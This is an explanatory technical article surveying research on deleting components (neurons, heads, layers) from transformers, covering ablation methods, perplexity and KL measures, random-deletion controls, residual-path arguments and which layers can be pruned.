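# Do neural networks stay coherent after a component is deleted?

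## What is deleted, and what does it mean for a model to stay coherent?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Almost all current language models use the transformer, a design introduced in 2017, or a close variant of it.

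Engineers remove parts of trained networks to make them smaller or faster, which is called pruning. Researchers use ablation to find out what a part does. They switch it off or replace its output while the rest of the network runs unchanged. Some safety researchers would like to remove a dangerous capability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, and keep everything else. The removed part is called a component, and it can be anything from a single weight to a whole layer. Some deletions have almost no noticeable effect, while others, sometimes of a single number, leave a model that only repeats itself.

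### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first looks up each token in a table of embeddings to get a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats the stream as a shared channel. Because the outputs are added together, any component's output can affect every later component, not just the next one. At the end, one more matrix turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

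The layers sit between the embeddings and that last matrix. Small models have a dozen and large ones have many more. A standard layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. The attention block consists of heads. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of information from them, which is how information moves from one token's stream to another's. The MLP handles each token separately, and its units are neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit that takes the residual stream at one position, applies its weight vector and a nonlinear function, and outputs one number, its activation. A further matrix turns the activations into a vector that the layer can add to the stream.

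Normalisation steps rescale the vector before the blocks use it. A common version divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector. Deleting one very large contribution usually shrinks this divisor, which makes all the other contributions larger after the next normalisation.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks a few to run. Removing an expert also requires masking the router, which means preventing it from choosing that expert.

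The units differ greatly in size. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 heads and blocks. Li and Subramani count 239,616 neurons in the same model. Deleting "1% of the components" could therefore mean deleting two attention heads or about 2,400 neurons.

For whole layers the arithmetic of deletion is short. Write x for the vector that enters a layer and f(x) for everything that the layer adds:

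x_next = x + f(x)

Deleting the layer removes f(x) and leaves

x_next = x

When a layer with a residual connection is deleted, the next layer receives the vector that the deleted layer would have received. This vector has the right length and still holds everything that earlier layers added. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, delete layers this way in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Another of their models, Falcon-H1-0.5B, runs attention side by side with a state-space path (SSM), which uses less computation to carry information along the text. Each block computes x + f_attention(x) + f_SSM(x), and they drop either the attention term or the SSM term. Token embeddings have no such bypass, so without them nothing enters the network.

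### Switching a part off

To switch off a component, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace its output, because the rest of the network still needs that input. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation uses its output on some other text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead use the constant that does the least damage, which they search for by gradient descent.

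Physical removal takes the weights out of the model. For a neuron, a head or a layer, this has the same effect as zero ablation, because the component contributes nothing in either case, but it also makes the model smaller. To get the effect of mean ablation in a pruned model, an engineer would have to add the component's average output back as a fixed vector. No ablation shows what a model trained without the component could do. Borobia and colleagues make this point about their own results, which measure how much the finished network depends on a part when there is no retraining to recover.

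Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree completely about one component. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the stream whatever the text is. Later layers learned their weights with that vector present, so zero ablation may severely disrupt them, making the head look vital. Mean ablation puts the same vector back, so nothing changes and the head looks useless. Both results are right, because the head carries no information about the text but the rest of the network depends on it. The output of a real component is usually a fixed average plus a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

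Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of what the component had computed about this particular input. "Spoofing" is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may resemble the signal for a different text or clash with the other components in a way that never occurred in training. They measured both in GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the constant that did the least damage caused only 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Roughly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the zero itself. This is one small model on one narrow task, but the gap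 is large enough to make any single zero-ablation figure suspect as a measure of how much a component's computation matters. The choice of replacement also matters when cutting a model down to one task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that under zero ablation the cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well.

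Also in 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared the methods on four models in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons (single entries of the heads' outputs) in steps of 10% until none remained, and repeated this with three random seeds. They also tested "peak" ablation, which sets each ablated neuron to its most common value. The table shows the percentage of top predictions that were correct with half of the attention neurons ablated. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in hidden tokens, and ViT classifies images.

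| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| resampled | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Zero, mean and peak ablation had similar effects because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, which makes the three replacement values nearly the same. Resampling did far more harm, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the substitute values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than the common practice of using a closely matched sentence. At 90% ablation the ranking of the methods was less stable, and in RoBERTa zero ablation did less harm than either mean or peak.

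More recent evidence is more favorable to zero ablation, at least for comparing one deletion with another. Li and Subramani repeated their 2026 experiments on five models with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of neurons. Agreement was weaker in Li and Janson's experiment on single components, where the zero-ablation ranking correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking from a careful method that swaps the names in the sentence. The mean-ablation ranking correlated with it at 0.83. Perhaps the peculiarities of single components average out in larger sets.

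### Three outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Deleting part of a model sometimes has no noticeable effect. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, a 2026 study that uses categories from brain injury, deleted 3.8 million randomly chosen weights from Gemma-3-1B, which has about a billion weights. The average length of its answers went from 27.4 to 27.3, and the variety of its vocabulary barely changed. The model may still have lost a skill that nobody tested.

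A model can also lose one skill and otherwise keep working. When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from the middle third of Falcon-H1, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 40% to zero. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.8% to 44.1%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. This is an imperfect example, because scores on the other knowledge and common-sense tests also fell by a fifth to a quarter, and the mathematics score after ablation is based on only 50 problems.

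In the worst case, the model produces degenerate output, which can be random tokens, endless repetition, or fluent sentences without content. In the Gemma experiment, deleting 3.8 million weights from the matrices that attention heads use to match tokens with each other cut the average answer length to 2.9.

A model is coherent after a deletion if it still produces fluent, relevant text and can do ordinary tasks. It may lose a specific ability, such as arithmetic or French, and remain coherent. The boundary is not sharp, and whether a damaged model counts as coherent depends partly on the measure used.

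The most common measure of coherence is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If damage to the model lowers only the last probability, to 0.001, the average loss rises to 2.42 and the perplexity to about 11.

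Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it can become very large after a damaging deletion. The intact Qwen3.5-0.8B has a loss of 2.03 and a perplexity of 7.6. Removing its six full-attention layers raises the loss to 6.44 and the perplexity to 625. Removing its 18 linear-attention layers (a variant of attention that takes less compute) instead raises them to 12.50 and 268,337. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a perplexity of 50,000. A perplexity above the vocabulary size means that the model gives the correct tokens less probability than uniform guessing would.

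Perplexity compares a model with real text. KL divergence compares it with its former self:

KL = Σ p_intact · ln(p_intact / p_damaged)

KL divergence sums over all possible next tokens and is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers one at a time and measured KL divergence, the share of top predictions that stayed the same, and the change in entropy, which is how spread out the probabilities are. The entropy showed that a model without its first layer spread its probability over very many tokens instead of settling on one and repeating it. KL divergence increases whether the change is for better or worse, so it needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

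Multiple-choice accuracy takes little compute to measure. It is also an easy test, because the model doesn't have to write a sentence; the scorer usually just checks which of the offered answers gets the highest probability. Scores also have a floor at the guessing rate, and small changes near that floor are not meaningful. When Falcon-H1's state-space path was removed, its MMLU score dropped to guessing level, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by four points. Accuracy on generated answers is a harder test. For GSM8K, the model has to write out a solution, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. This is one reason the measures can give different results for the same damaged model.

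Finally, someone can read the text the model produces. *Artificial Aphasias* does this systematically by having a second language model score each answer for a list of clinical symptoms, including perseveration (repeating oneself), jargon, invented words and empty speech. This is slower or more expensive than measuring perplexity, and the scorer can make mistakes, but none of the other measures here assesses fluency directly.

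### The size-matched random control

If a researcher deletes 5,000 neurons that respond to grammar and the model's output becomes ungrammatical, those neurons may handle grammar, or deleting any 5,000 neurons might have had the same effect. A size-matched random control distinguishes these explanations by deleting the same number of randomly chosen components and comparing the results. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, a 2025 paper, ran this experiment. Disabling 5,228 chosen neurons, 1.1% of the model's total, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons, drawn layer by layer.

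Li and Subramani turn the comparison into a score, which they call necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after random deletion − accuracy after targeted deletion) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 100% intact, 90% after a random deletion and 30% after the targeted one, the necessity is 0.6. The random sets match the target in both the number of heads and the number of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about 4% of these components are MLP blocks, but they make up as much as 41% of the sets that matter for a task. Random sets drawn without this matching would consist almost entirely of heads, each a much smaller piece of the network than an MLP block, and would make any targeted set look unusually important.

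Size can mislead in other ways. A neuron with a strong signal disturbs the stream more than one with a weak signal, whatever its function. To control for this, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of neurons tied to single languages, shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same distance, relative to each neuron's normal spread, and got about 1% of the effect. *Explanation Multiplicity*, also from 2026, measured how often two defensible analyses of a model disagree about which parts produce a behaviour. When sets of all sizes were pooled, the sets of parts that the analyses found disagreed more than random sets did (73% against 68%), but when size was held fixed, they disagreed less (27% against 42%).

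One random draw is not enough for a baseline, because a few components matter far more than the rest and the draw may include one. Even an average over several draws can be distorted by a single trial, as Borobia and colleagues' results for Qwen show. Removing the model's six full-attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, while removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154 over five trials, 66 times as high. But one of those trials removed the first layer and scored 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, so without that trial, removing the attention layers did more damage than removing random ones.

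Wilam drew 200 random sets of neurons for each comparison and still found a long tail, because a few sets included neurons on which much of the model depends. He targeted the neurons that respond most to particular elements of the Python programming language, 5% of all neurons in a code model. For the keyword "try", deleting them raised the loss at positions where the grammar fixes the next token by 5.95 more than deleting an average random set did, which multiplies the perplexity there by nearly 400. The number of draws also limits how strong a statistical claim can be. With B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this formula for tests against randomised networks, and it also applies to random deletions. Getting below the customary 0.05 therefore takes at least 20 draws, and three draws, a common number in this literature,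 cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

If deleting chosen components harms a model more than deleting random ones, the chosen components matter, but they may matter for every task. Li and Subramani checked this by deleting the components they had found for one task and testing the model on another. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, chosen by their main selection method, deleting a task's own components reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's components. For single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Anyone trying to remove one capability and keep the rest needs to compare the deletion with deleting another task's components, as well as with deleting random ones.

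## Why can a network run with a layer missing?

In a plain chain of layers, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. With three layers, the result is

y3 = f3(f2(f1(y0)))

In a network without residual connections, removing the second layer, f2, means the third layer receives the first layer's output, which it wasn't trained to process. In a residual network, the residual stream still carries everything the earlier layers wrote to it on to the layers after the missing one.

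### Counting the paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, took this argument further. They treated a residual network as a huge collection of overlapping smaller networks, half of which survive any single deletion. For two blocks, the residual formula gives

y1 = y0 + f1(y0)

y2 = y1 + f2(y1) = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0))

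Suppose for simplicity that f2 is linear, which means that its output for a sum is the sum of its outputs. Then

y2 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0) + f2(f1(y0))

Each of the four terms is a path from input to output. The signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Deleting the second block removes the two terms that contain f2 and leaves y0 + f1(y0). Half the paths avoid any given block, so one deletion reduces 2^n paths to 2^(n−1). A plain chain without skip connections has only the path f2(f1(y0)), so deleting either block breaks it.

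Veit and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their residual network had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks. For the plain chain, they used a 15-layer VGG, an older design without residual connections, and gave it the same width throughout so that any layer could be removed. The VGG's error rate rose to about 90%, the same as guessing, when they deleted any one layer. Deleting one block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that lower the image's resolution, where the error rose modestly. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, gave similar results.

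The comparison slightly favors the residual network, because one block is only a fifty-fourth of it, while one layer is a fifteenth of VGG. But the residual network also tolerated much larger cuts. With 10 of its 54 blocks removed, its error rose from 6% to around 20%, which is still far better than guessing. The error increased smoothly as more blocks were removed, much as it does when models are removed from an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are combined). With 20 blocks removed, performance dropped severely.

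The path count alone would not predict these numbers, since deleting 10 blocks leaves only 2^44 of the 2^54 paths, or about one in a thousand. Most paths therefore can't have mattered much. Veit and colleagues measured how much paths of each length contribute to the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training. Almost all of it came through paths that use between 5 and 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Short paths are also more likely to survive deletion. After 10 random deletions, a path through 5 blocks has a 34% chance of being intact, while a path through 27 blocks, the average length, has a 0.04% chance. After 20 deletions, the chance for a 5-block path falls to 9%, which fits the severe drop in performance. However, the paths that contribute most to the gradient during training may not be the ones that contribute most to the finished network's output.

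The count is also the same for every block, so it cannot explain why the resolution-lowering blocks matter more than others, or why language models fail without their first layer. It also depends on what is treated as a block. A 12-layer transformer has 2^12 paths if each layer is one block, and 2^24 if attention and MLP are separate blocks. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network splits exactly into 2^n separate terms only when its blocks are linear. Real networks have nonlinear blocks, which leave a remainder that belongs to no single path.

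A more formal version of the argument gives the paths different weights. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's output by a factor λ and expand the network as a series:

output = z + λ · (terms through one block) + λ² · (terms through two blocks) + …

Here z is the vector that enters the first block. Suppose there are 54 blocks, λ = 1/54, and all terms have the same size before weighting. The 24,804 three-block combinations together then count for less than a sixth as much as the 54 one-block terms. Standard networks have no explicit λ, but blocks whose outputs are small compared with the residual stream have much the same effect, because a small output changes the next block's input only a little. Dherin and Munn also note that the paths share weights, so they are not independent models like the members of a real ensemble.

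### How far the stream turns

The immediate damage from deleting a block depends on how large its output was relative to the stream. Because normalisation removes most of the information about the stream's length, what matters is mainly the change in direction. If the block's output is perpendicular to the stream, the angle follows from

tan(angle) = length of the output / length of the stream

A block that adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a residual stream of length 100 turns the stream by about 3 degrees, so deleting the block leaves the next one with almost the same input direction. If the vector has length 10 and the stream has length 2, the turn is about 79 degrees, and deleting the block gives the next one an input that points in a very different direction from usual. A vector parallel to the stream changes only the stream's length, and normalisation removes most of that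 difference.

Early blocks tend to change the stream's direction more than later ones, because the stream grows. Suppose that the embedding has length 1 and that each block adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the stream. The first block turns the stream by 45 degrees. By the hundredth block, the stream has length 10, and an addition of the same size turns it by less than 6 degrees. Later blocks could compensate by writing larger vectors, but weight decay, a standard part of training that pushes weights towards zero, discourages this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the residual design itself therefore causes weak late layers.

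Measurements on real models roughly match this picture. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares the size of each layer's output with that of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The simple growth argument predicts a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop or the final rise. The first layer of GPT-2 Small is an extreme case of a large write into a short stream. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) reports that the stream leaves that layer about 11 times as long as it entered, so the layer's output must be at least ten times as long as the embedding.

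### What later layers do with the error

The missing output is only the first part of the damage. Every later block now reads a slightly wrong input and writes a slightly wrong output, which can enlarge the error or shrink it. Basu and colleagues track the error relative to the stream. If h is the correct stream at some layer and e is the difference between the correct and the disturbed stream, they define

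V = |e|² / |h|²

ρ = V after the layer / V before the layer

A ρ below 1 means that the layer shrinks the relative error, which can happen even while the error itself grows. If an error of length 5 in a stream of length 100 becomes an error of length 6 in a stream of length 150, the error has grown by a fifth but the stream has grown by half, so ρ is 0.64. If the error had instead doubled to 10 while the stream reached only 105, ρ would be about 3.6. The effect compounds with depth, so thirty layers with ρ = 0.9 shrink the relative length of an error to about a fifth, while thirty with ρ = 1.1 make it about four times as large.

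To measure ρ, they added small disturbances to the embeddings of six models and followed them through the layers. In GPT-2 Small, all 11 steps between layers dampened the error. In GPT-2 Medium, 21 of 23 did, but the last layer had a ρ of about 2. Results were more mixed in larger models. In Mistral-7B, 17 of 31 steps dampened the error and the highest ρ was 1.14. In Qwen3-8B, 18 of 35 did and the highest was 1.33. So later layers don't always absorb errors. In the larger models the relative error seems to stay roughly level, which agrees with earlier work, cited in *Echo* (2026), that found small disturbances grow with depth about as fast as the stream does. Deleting a whole layer is usually a much bigger disturbance than these, so the ratios may not carry over. In Mistral-7B, a layer's ρ did not significantly predict how much harm its removal did.

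The direction of the error matters too. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared disturbances of equal initial size. By the final layer, those that changed the stream's direction had grown to 24.8 times their initial size, and those that changed its length to 7.8 times, partly because normalisation absorbs changes of length. These are absolute sizes, so they don't contradict a steady or falling ρ.

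Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten school mathematics problems and measured how much each later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although the late layers still mattered for the prediction of the current token. The ensemble picture therefore fits the second half of this model better than the first, where layers depend more on one another's results. These effects all involve errors passing through layers that operate as usual. In a separate effect, some components change their output in a way that compensates for a missing one.

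### Training with parts missing

Training can also prepare a network for deletion. Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. This discourages co-adaptation, in which neurons are useful only alongside particular others, because any of those others may be absent. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout is one reason GPT-2 withstands layer deletion better than Pythia, a family of research models.

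Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, applied the idea to whole residual blocks. Block l of L takes part in a training step with probability

p_l = 1 − (l/L) · (1 − p_L)

"Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth" proposes randomly skipping blocks during training to make training easier. The probability of keeping a block falls from nearly 1 for the first blocks to 0.5 for the last, so about 40 of 54 blocks are active on average. All blocks run at test time. On CIFAR-10, this method reduced the error from 6.41% to 5.25% and the training time from nearly 21 hours to about 15. It did not improve accuracy on ImageNet. When Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a network trained this way, it was only slightly more robust than an ordinary one. Single deletions did so little harm to the ordinary network that there was little room for improvement.

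*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, a way of training transformers so that a user can later cut them to a chosen depth. It skips layers at random during training, at a rate of 0.2 in the paper's experiments. Even with all its layers in place, a 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop was slightly better than the standard version, with a perplexity of 18.3 against 18.7 on the test set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Cut to 8 layers by removing every other one, it had a perplexity of 20.78 on the validation set, and further training improved this only to 20.56. The cut-down models also did better than models of the same depth trained from scratch, while standard transformers cut in the same way performed poorly. The choice of layers still mattered, and removing the first or last half in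 one piece was particularly harmful.

Developers of large language models have mostly abandoned dropout since then. Its main use was to prevent memorisation, and these models have little opportunity to memorise their training text because they usually see it only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without any dropout were the most capable. But that study concerned dropout of individual features, and Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Drop Dropout* that dropping whole layers is still worthwhile. They recommend a drop rate that rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last, with all the rates declining to zero by the end of training. The table converts their validation losses to perplexities.

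| Model | Maximum drop rate | Intact | Every other layer skipped | Last quarter of layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | none | 6.4 | 71 | 52 |
| 1.8B | 0.6 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| 3.9B | none | 5.7 | 630 | 46 |
| 3.9B | 0.8 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 8.2B | 0.99 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Both 3.9B models have the same residual connections, and skipping every other layer removes the same share of paths from each. Afterwards, the model trained with layer dropout has a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 630 for the model trained without it. Residual connections make it possible for a network to run with half its layers missing, but for a cut this large, training largely determines whether it runs well. Layer dropout barely reduced the 3.9B model's performance with all layers in place, and it saved 20% of the training computation. The 8.2B model had no counterpart trained without layer dropout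 for comparison.

The benefit depends on which layers are dropped during training. In smaller models, Elhoushi and colleagues also tried dropping only every other layer. This gave the best tolerance for skipping scattered layers but, unlike the rising schedule, did not help when the model had to stop early. They trained the models in the table on 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers now commonly use, and did not measure whether the tolerance for skipping lasts through longer training. They have not tested mixture-of-experts models either.

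*One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) trains a model to run with varying numbers of passes through a loop, so a user can shorten the computation by choosing fewer passes instead of deleting layers. Varying the number of passes only in the last quarter of training added an estimated 16% to the training computation. With a single pass, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary one trained on the same data, and each additional pass improved its accuracy.

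## Which layers can be removed, and how many?

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 to 32 on a million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. In one experiment they deleted a single layer. In another they swapped two neighbouring layers, so that layer 7, for example, ran before layer 6. Without any retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers kept more of it.

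Those figures do not apply to the first layer. Deleting it, or swapping it with the second, left predictions close to random. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding table. In Pythia, a layer's attention block and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP handles each token without information from its neighbours, as a lookup table would. The residual connection helps little, because the stream that bypasses the first layer holds only the bare embedding, which the second layer never received in training.

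Deleting a middle layer or swapping two neighbouring ones did little harm. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers matters less than having both. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages, which would explain why how well it tolerates losing a layer depends on the layer's depth. They looked for signs of these stages in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, a family of small Microsoft models.

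In the first stage, detokenization, early layers join tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a long word. Attention heads in these layers put more weight on the previous five tokens than later heads do. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head moves information from the first pieces of a four-token word to its last piece.

In the second stage, feature engineering, layers add information about meaning but make little progress towards a prediction. The evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the stream after an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Through roughly the first half of the layers, this early prediction gets hardly any closer to the final one.

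Lad and colleagues place the start of the third stage, prediction ensembling, around the model's midpoint, where its next-token prediction begins to converge. "Prediction neurons", whose outputs raise the probability of particular tokens, appear at about the same depth and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, they are outnumbered by "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens, and the MLP outputs have their largest norm. In this fourth stage, residual sharpening, the model removes leftover information and sets its final confidence.

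If many neurons across many layers contribute to predicting the next token, removing one layer removes only a few of those contributions. In a small test that supports this, Lad and colleagues used the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to train simple classifiers that predict whether the next token ends in "ing". Every classifier that used a group of neurons beat every classifier that used one neuron, and some of the group classifiers beat the model's own top prediction.

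Most of the other evidence is correlational, in that certain neurons are common at depths where deletion does little harm. Voting also doesn't explain why models tolerate losing second-stage layers, which are supposed to build features rather than vote. Lad and colleagues describe the stage boundaries as fuzzy and note that averaging over many tokens may hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

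### Scores for choosing layers

A model with 31 candidate layers for removal has 465 possible pairs but 7.9 million possible sets of eight, so testing every set soon becomes impractical. Researchers instead rank layers by a score they can compute from a few runs of the intact model.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a block of consecutive layers that barely turns the stream. They measure the turn as an angle:

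d = (1/π) · arccos( (x_a · x_b) / (|x_a| |x_b|) )

Here x_a is the stream entering the block and x_b is the stream leaving it, both at the last token of a text, because only that token's stream can contain information from the whole text. The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. To remove n layers, Gromov and colleagues compute d for every block of n consecutive layers, average it over sample texts, delete the block with the smallest average and connect the layers on either side. They can then briefly retrain the model to repair the damage.

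Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately with a measure that they call block influence:

BI = 1 − average of (x_in · x_out) / (|x_in| |x_out|)

The average covers all tokens in a sample of text. The method deletes the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be adjacent.

Basu and colleagues delete the layers whose contraction factor ρ is closest to 1, where ρ is the squared relative error after a layer divided by the squared relative error before it. A layer that did nothing would have a ρ of exactly 1, but a layer can also change the stream a great deal without changing the relative error.

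A made-up example shows how far the scores can diverge. The stream entering one layer is (4, 3), and the layer adds (−1, 1), giving (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is (4·3 + 3·4) / (5·5) = 0.96, and the block influence is 0.04. The angle is 16.3 degrees, which gives a d of 0.09. A different layer also receives (4, 3) but adds another (4, 3), giving (8, 6). The direction is unchanged, so d and the block influence are both 0, and this layer looks safer to delete.

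Suppose the input has an error of length 0.5, so its squared relative error is 0.25/25 = 0.01, and neither layer changes the error itself. After the turning layer, the squared relative error is still 0.01, so ρ is 1. After the doubling layer, it is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, so ρ is 0.25. By this score, the turning layer is safer to delete.

Something similar happens in LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 32 layers. Basu and colleagues used each measure to choose eight layers to remove. With block influence, they chose deep layers, from 21 to 29. With ρ, they chose almost entirely middle layers, from 7 to 14. The two sets had no layer in common. The table gives the perplexity after removal, compared with 5.47 for the intact model. The last column is the best result they report from a search over all possible sets.

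| Layers removed | ρ closest to 1 | Lowest block influence | Layers at the end | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.13 | 6.30 | 6.99 | 6.02 |
| 4 | 7.92 | 8.45 | 9.96 | 7.01 |
| 6 | 10.67 | 15.47 | 15.47 | 8.75 |
| 8 | 14.62 | 23.75 | 25.41 | 11.61 |

Removing layers by ρ gave better perplexity than removing them by block influence, though still much worse than removing the best set. On four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, block influence worked better. With four layers removed, the model averaged 68.2% using block influence and 65.1% using ρ, compared with 72.3% intact. So even for one model, the best layers to remove depend on the task. A score that weighted block influence and ρ equally led to removing a mixture of middle and deep layers. With eight layers removed, it gave the best perplexity of the three scores, 14.2 in a separate run.

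No score was best on every model. With four layers removed, block influence gave a lower perplexity than ρ on Mistral-7B (8.2 against 9.0) but a higher one on Qwen3.5-2B, a much newer model (46.2 against 33.4). Choosing layers by either score was far better than removing the last four, which raised the perplexity to 62 in Mistral and 2,467 in Qwen. Three random choices in Mistral gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7.

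### Where the removable layers are

Basu and colleagues also removed layers from LLaMA-2-7B one at a time. For 21 of the 31 layers they tested, removal raised the perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12, counting from 0, raised it least, by 0.22, while removing layer 0 or 1 was catastrophic. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers and a very similar design, the most removable layers were much deeper, from 23 to 27.

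The common advice to cut the deep layers first holds for Llama but not for every model family. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) lists the layers with the lowest block influence in several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten lowest were layers 20 to 29 of 32. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the 11 lowest lay between layers 4 and 20, and eight of them were in the first half of the network. Gromov and colleagues had already found that the original Qwen models were unusual in having blocks of early layers that barely changed the direction of the residual stream.

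Most studies agree that the last layer should stay. Gromov and colleagues found that blocks containing it turned the stream by the largest or nearly the largest angle of any block of the same size. Men and colleagues traced the layer's importance to its MLP. In their test on 100 samples from a collection of books, the intact Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.60. Removing the whole last layer raised it to 13.37, removing only that layer's MLP raised it to 12.35, and removing only its attention block raised it to 7.65. They conclude that the last MLP works as part of the final step that turns the stream into token probabilities.

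### How many layers can go

The first large tests, in 2024, found that a surprisingly large share of layers could be removed. Gromov and colleagues removed progressively larger blocks of layers from seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU. Accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. With healing, the drop came after removing 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 family, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Without healing, it came slightly earlier. Larger models tolerated more removal, perhaps because they were trained on less text per parameter and so had more spare capacity, or because they had more layers.

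Prediction of ordinary text was more sensitive to layer removal than MMLU accuracy was. After healing, the average loss rose steadily as more layers were removed, with no flat region at the start. Without healing, the loss reached the level of random guessing at about the same point at which MMLU accuracy collapsed.

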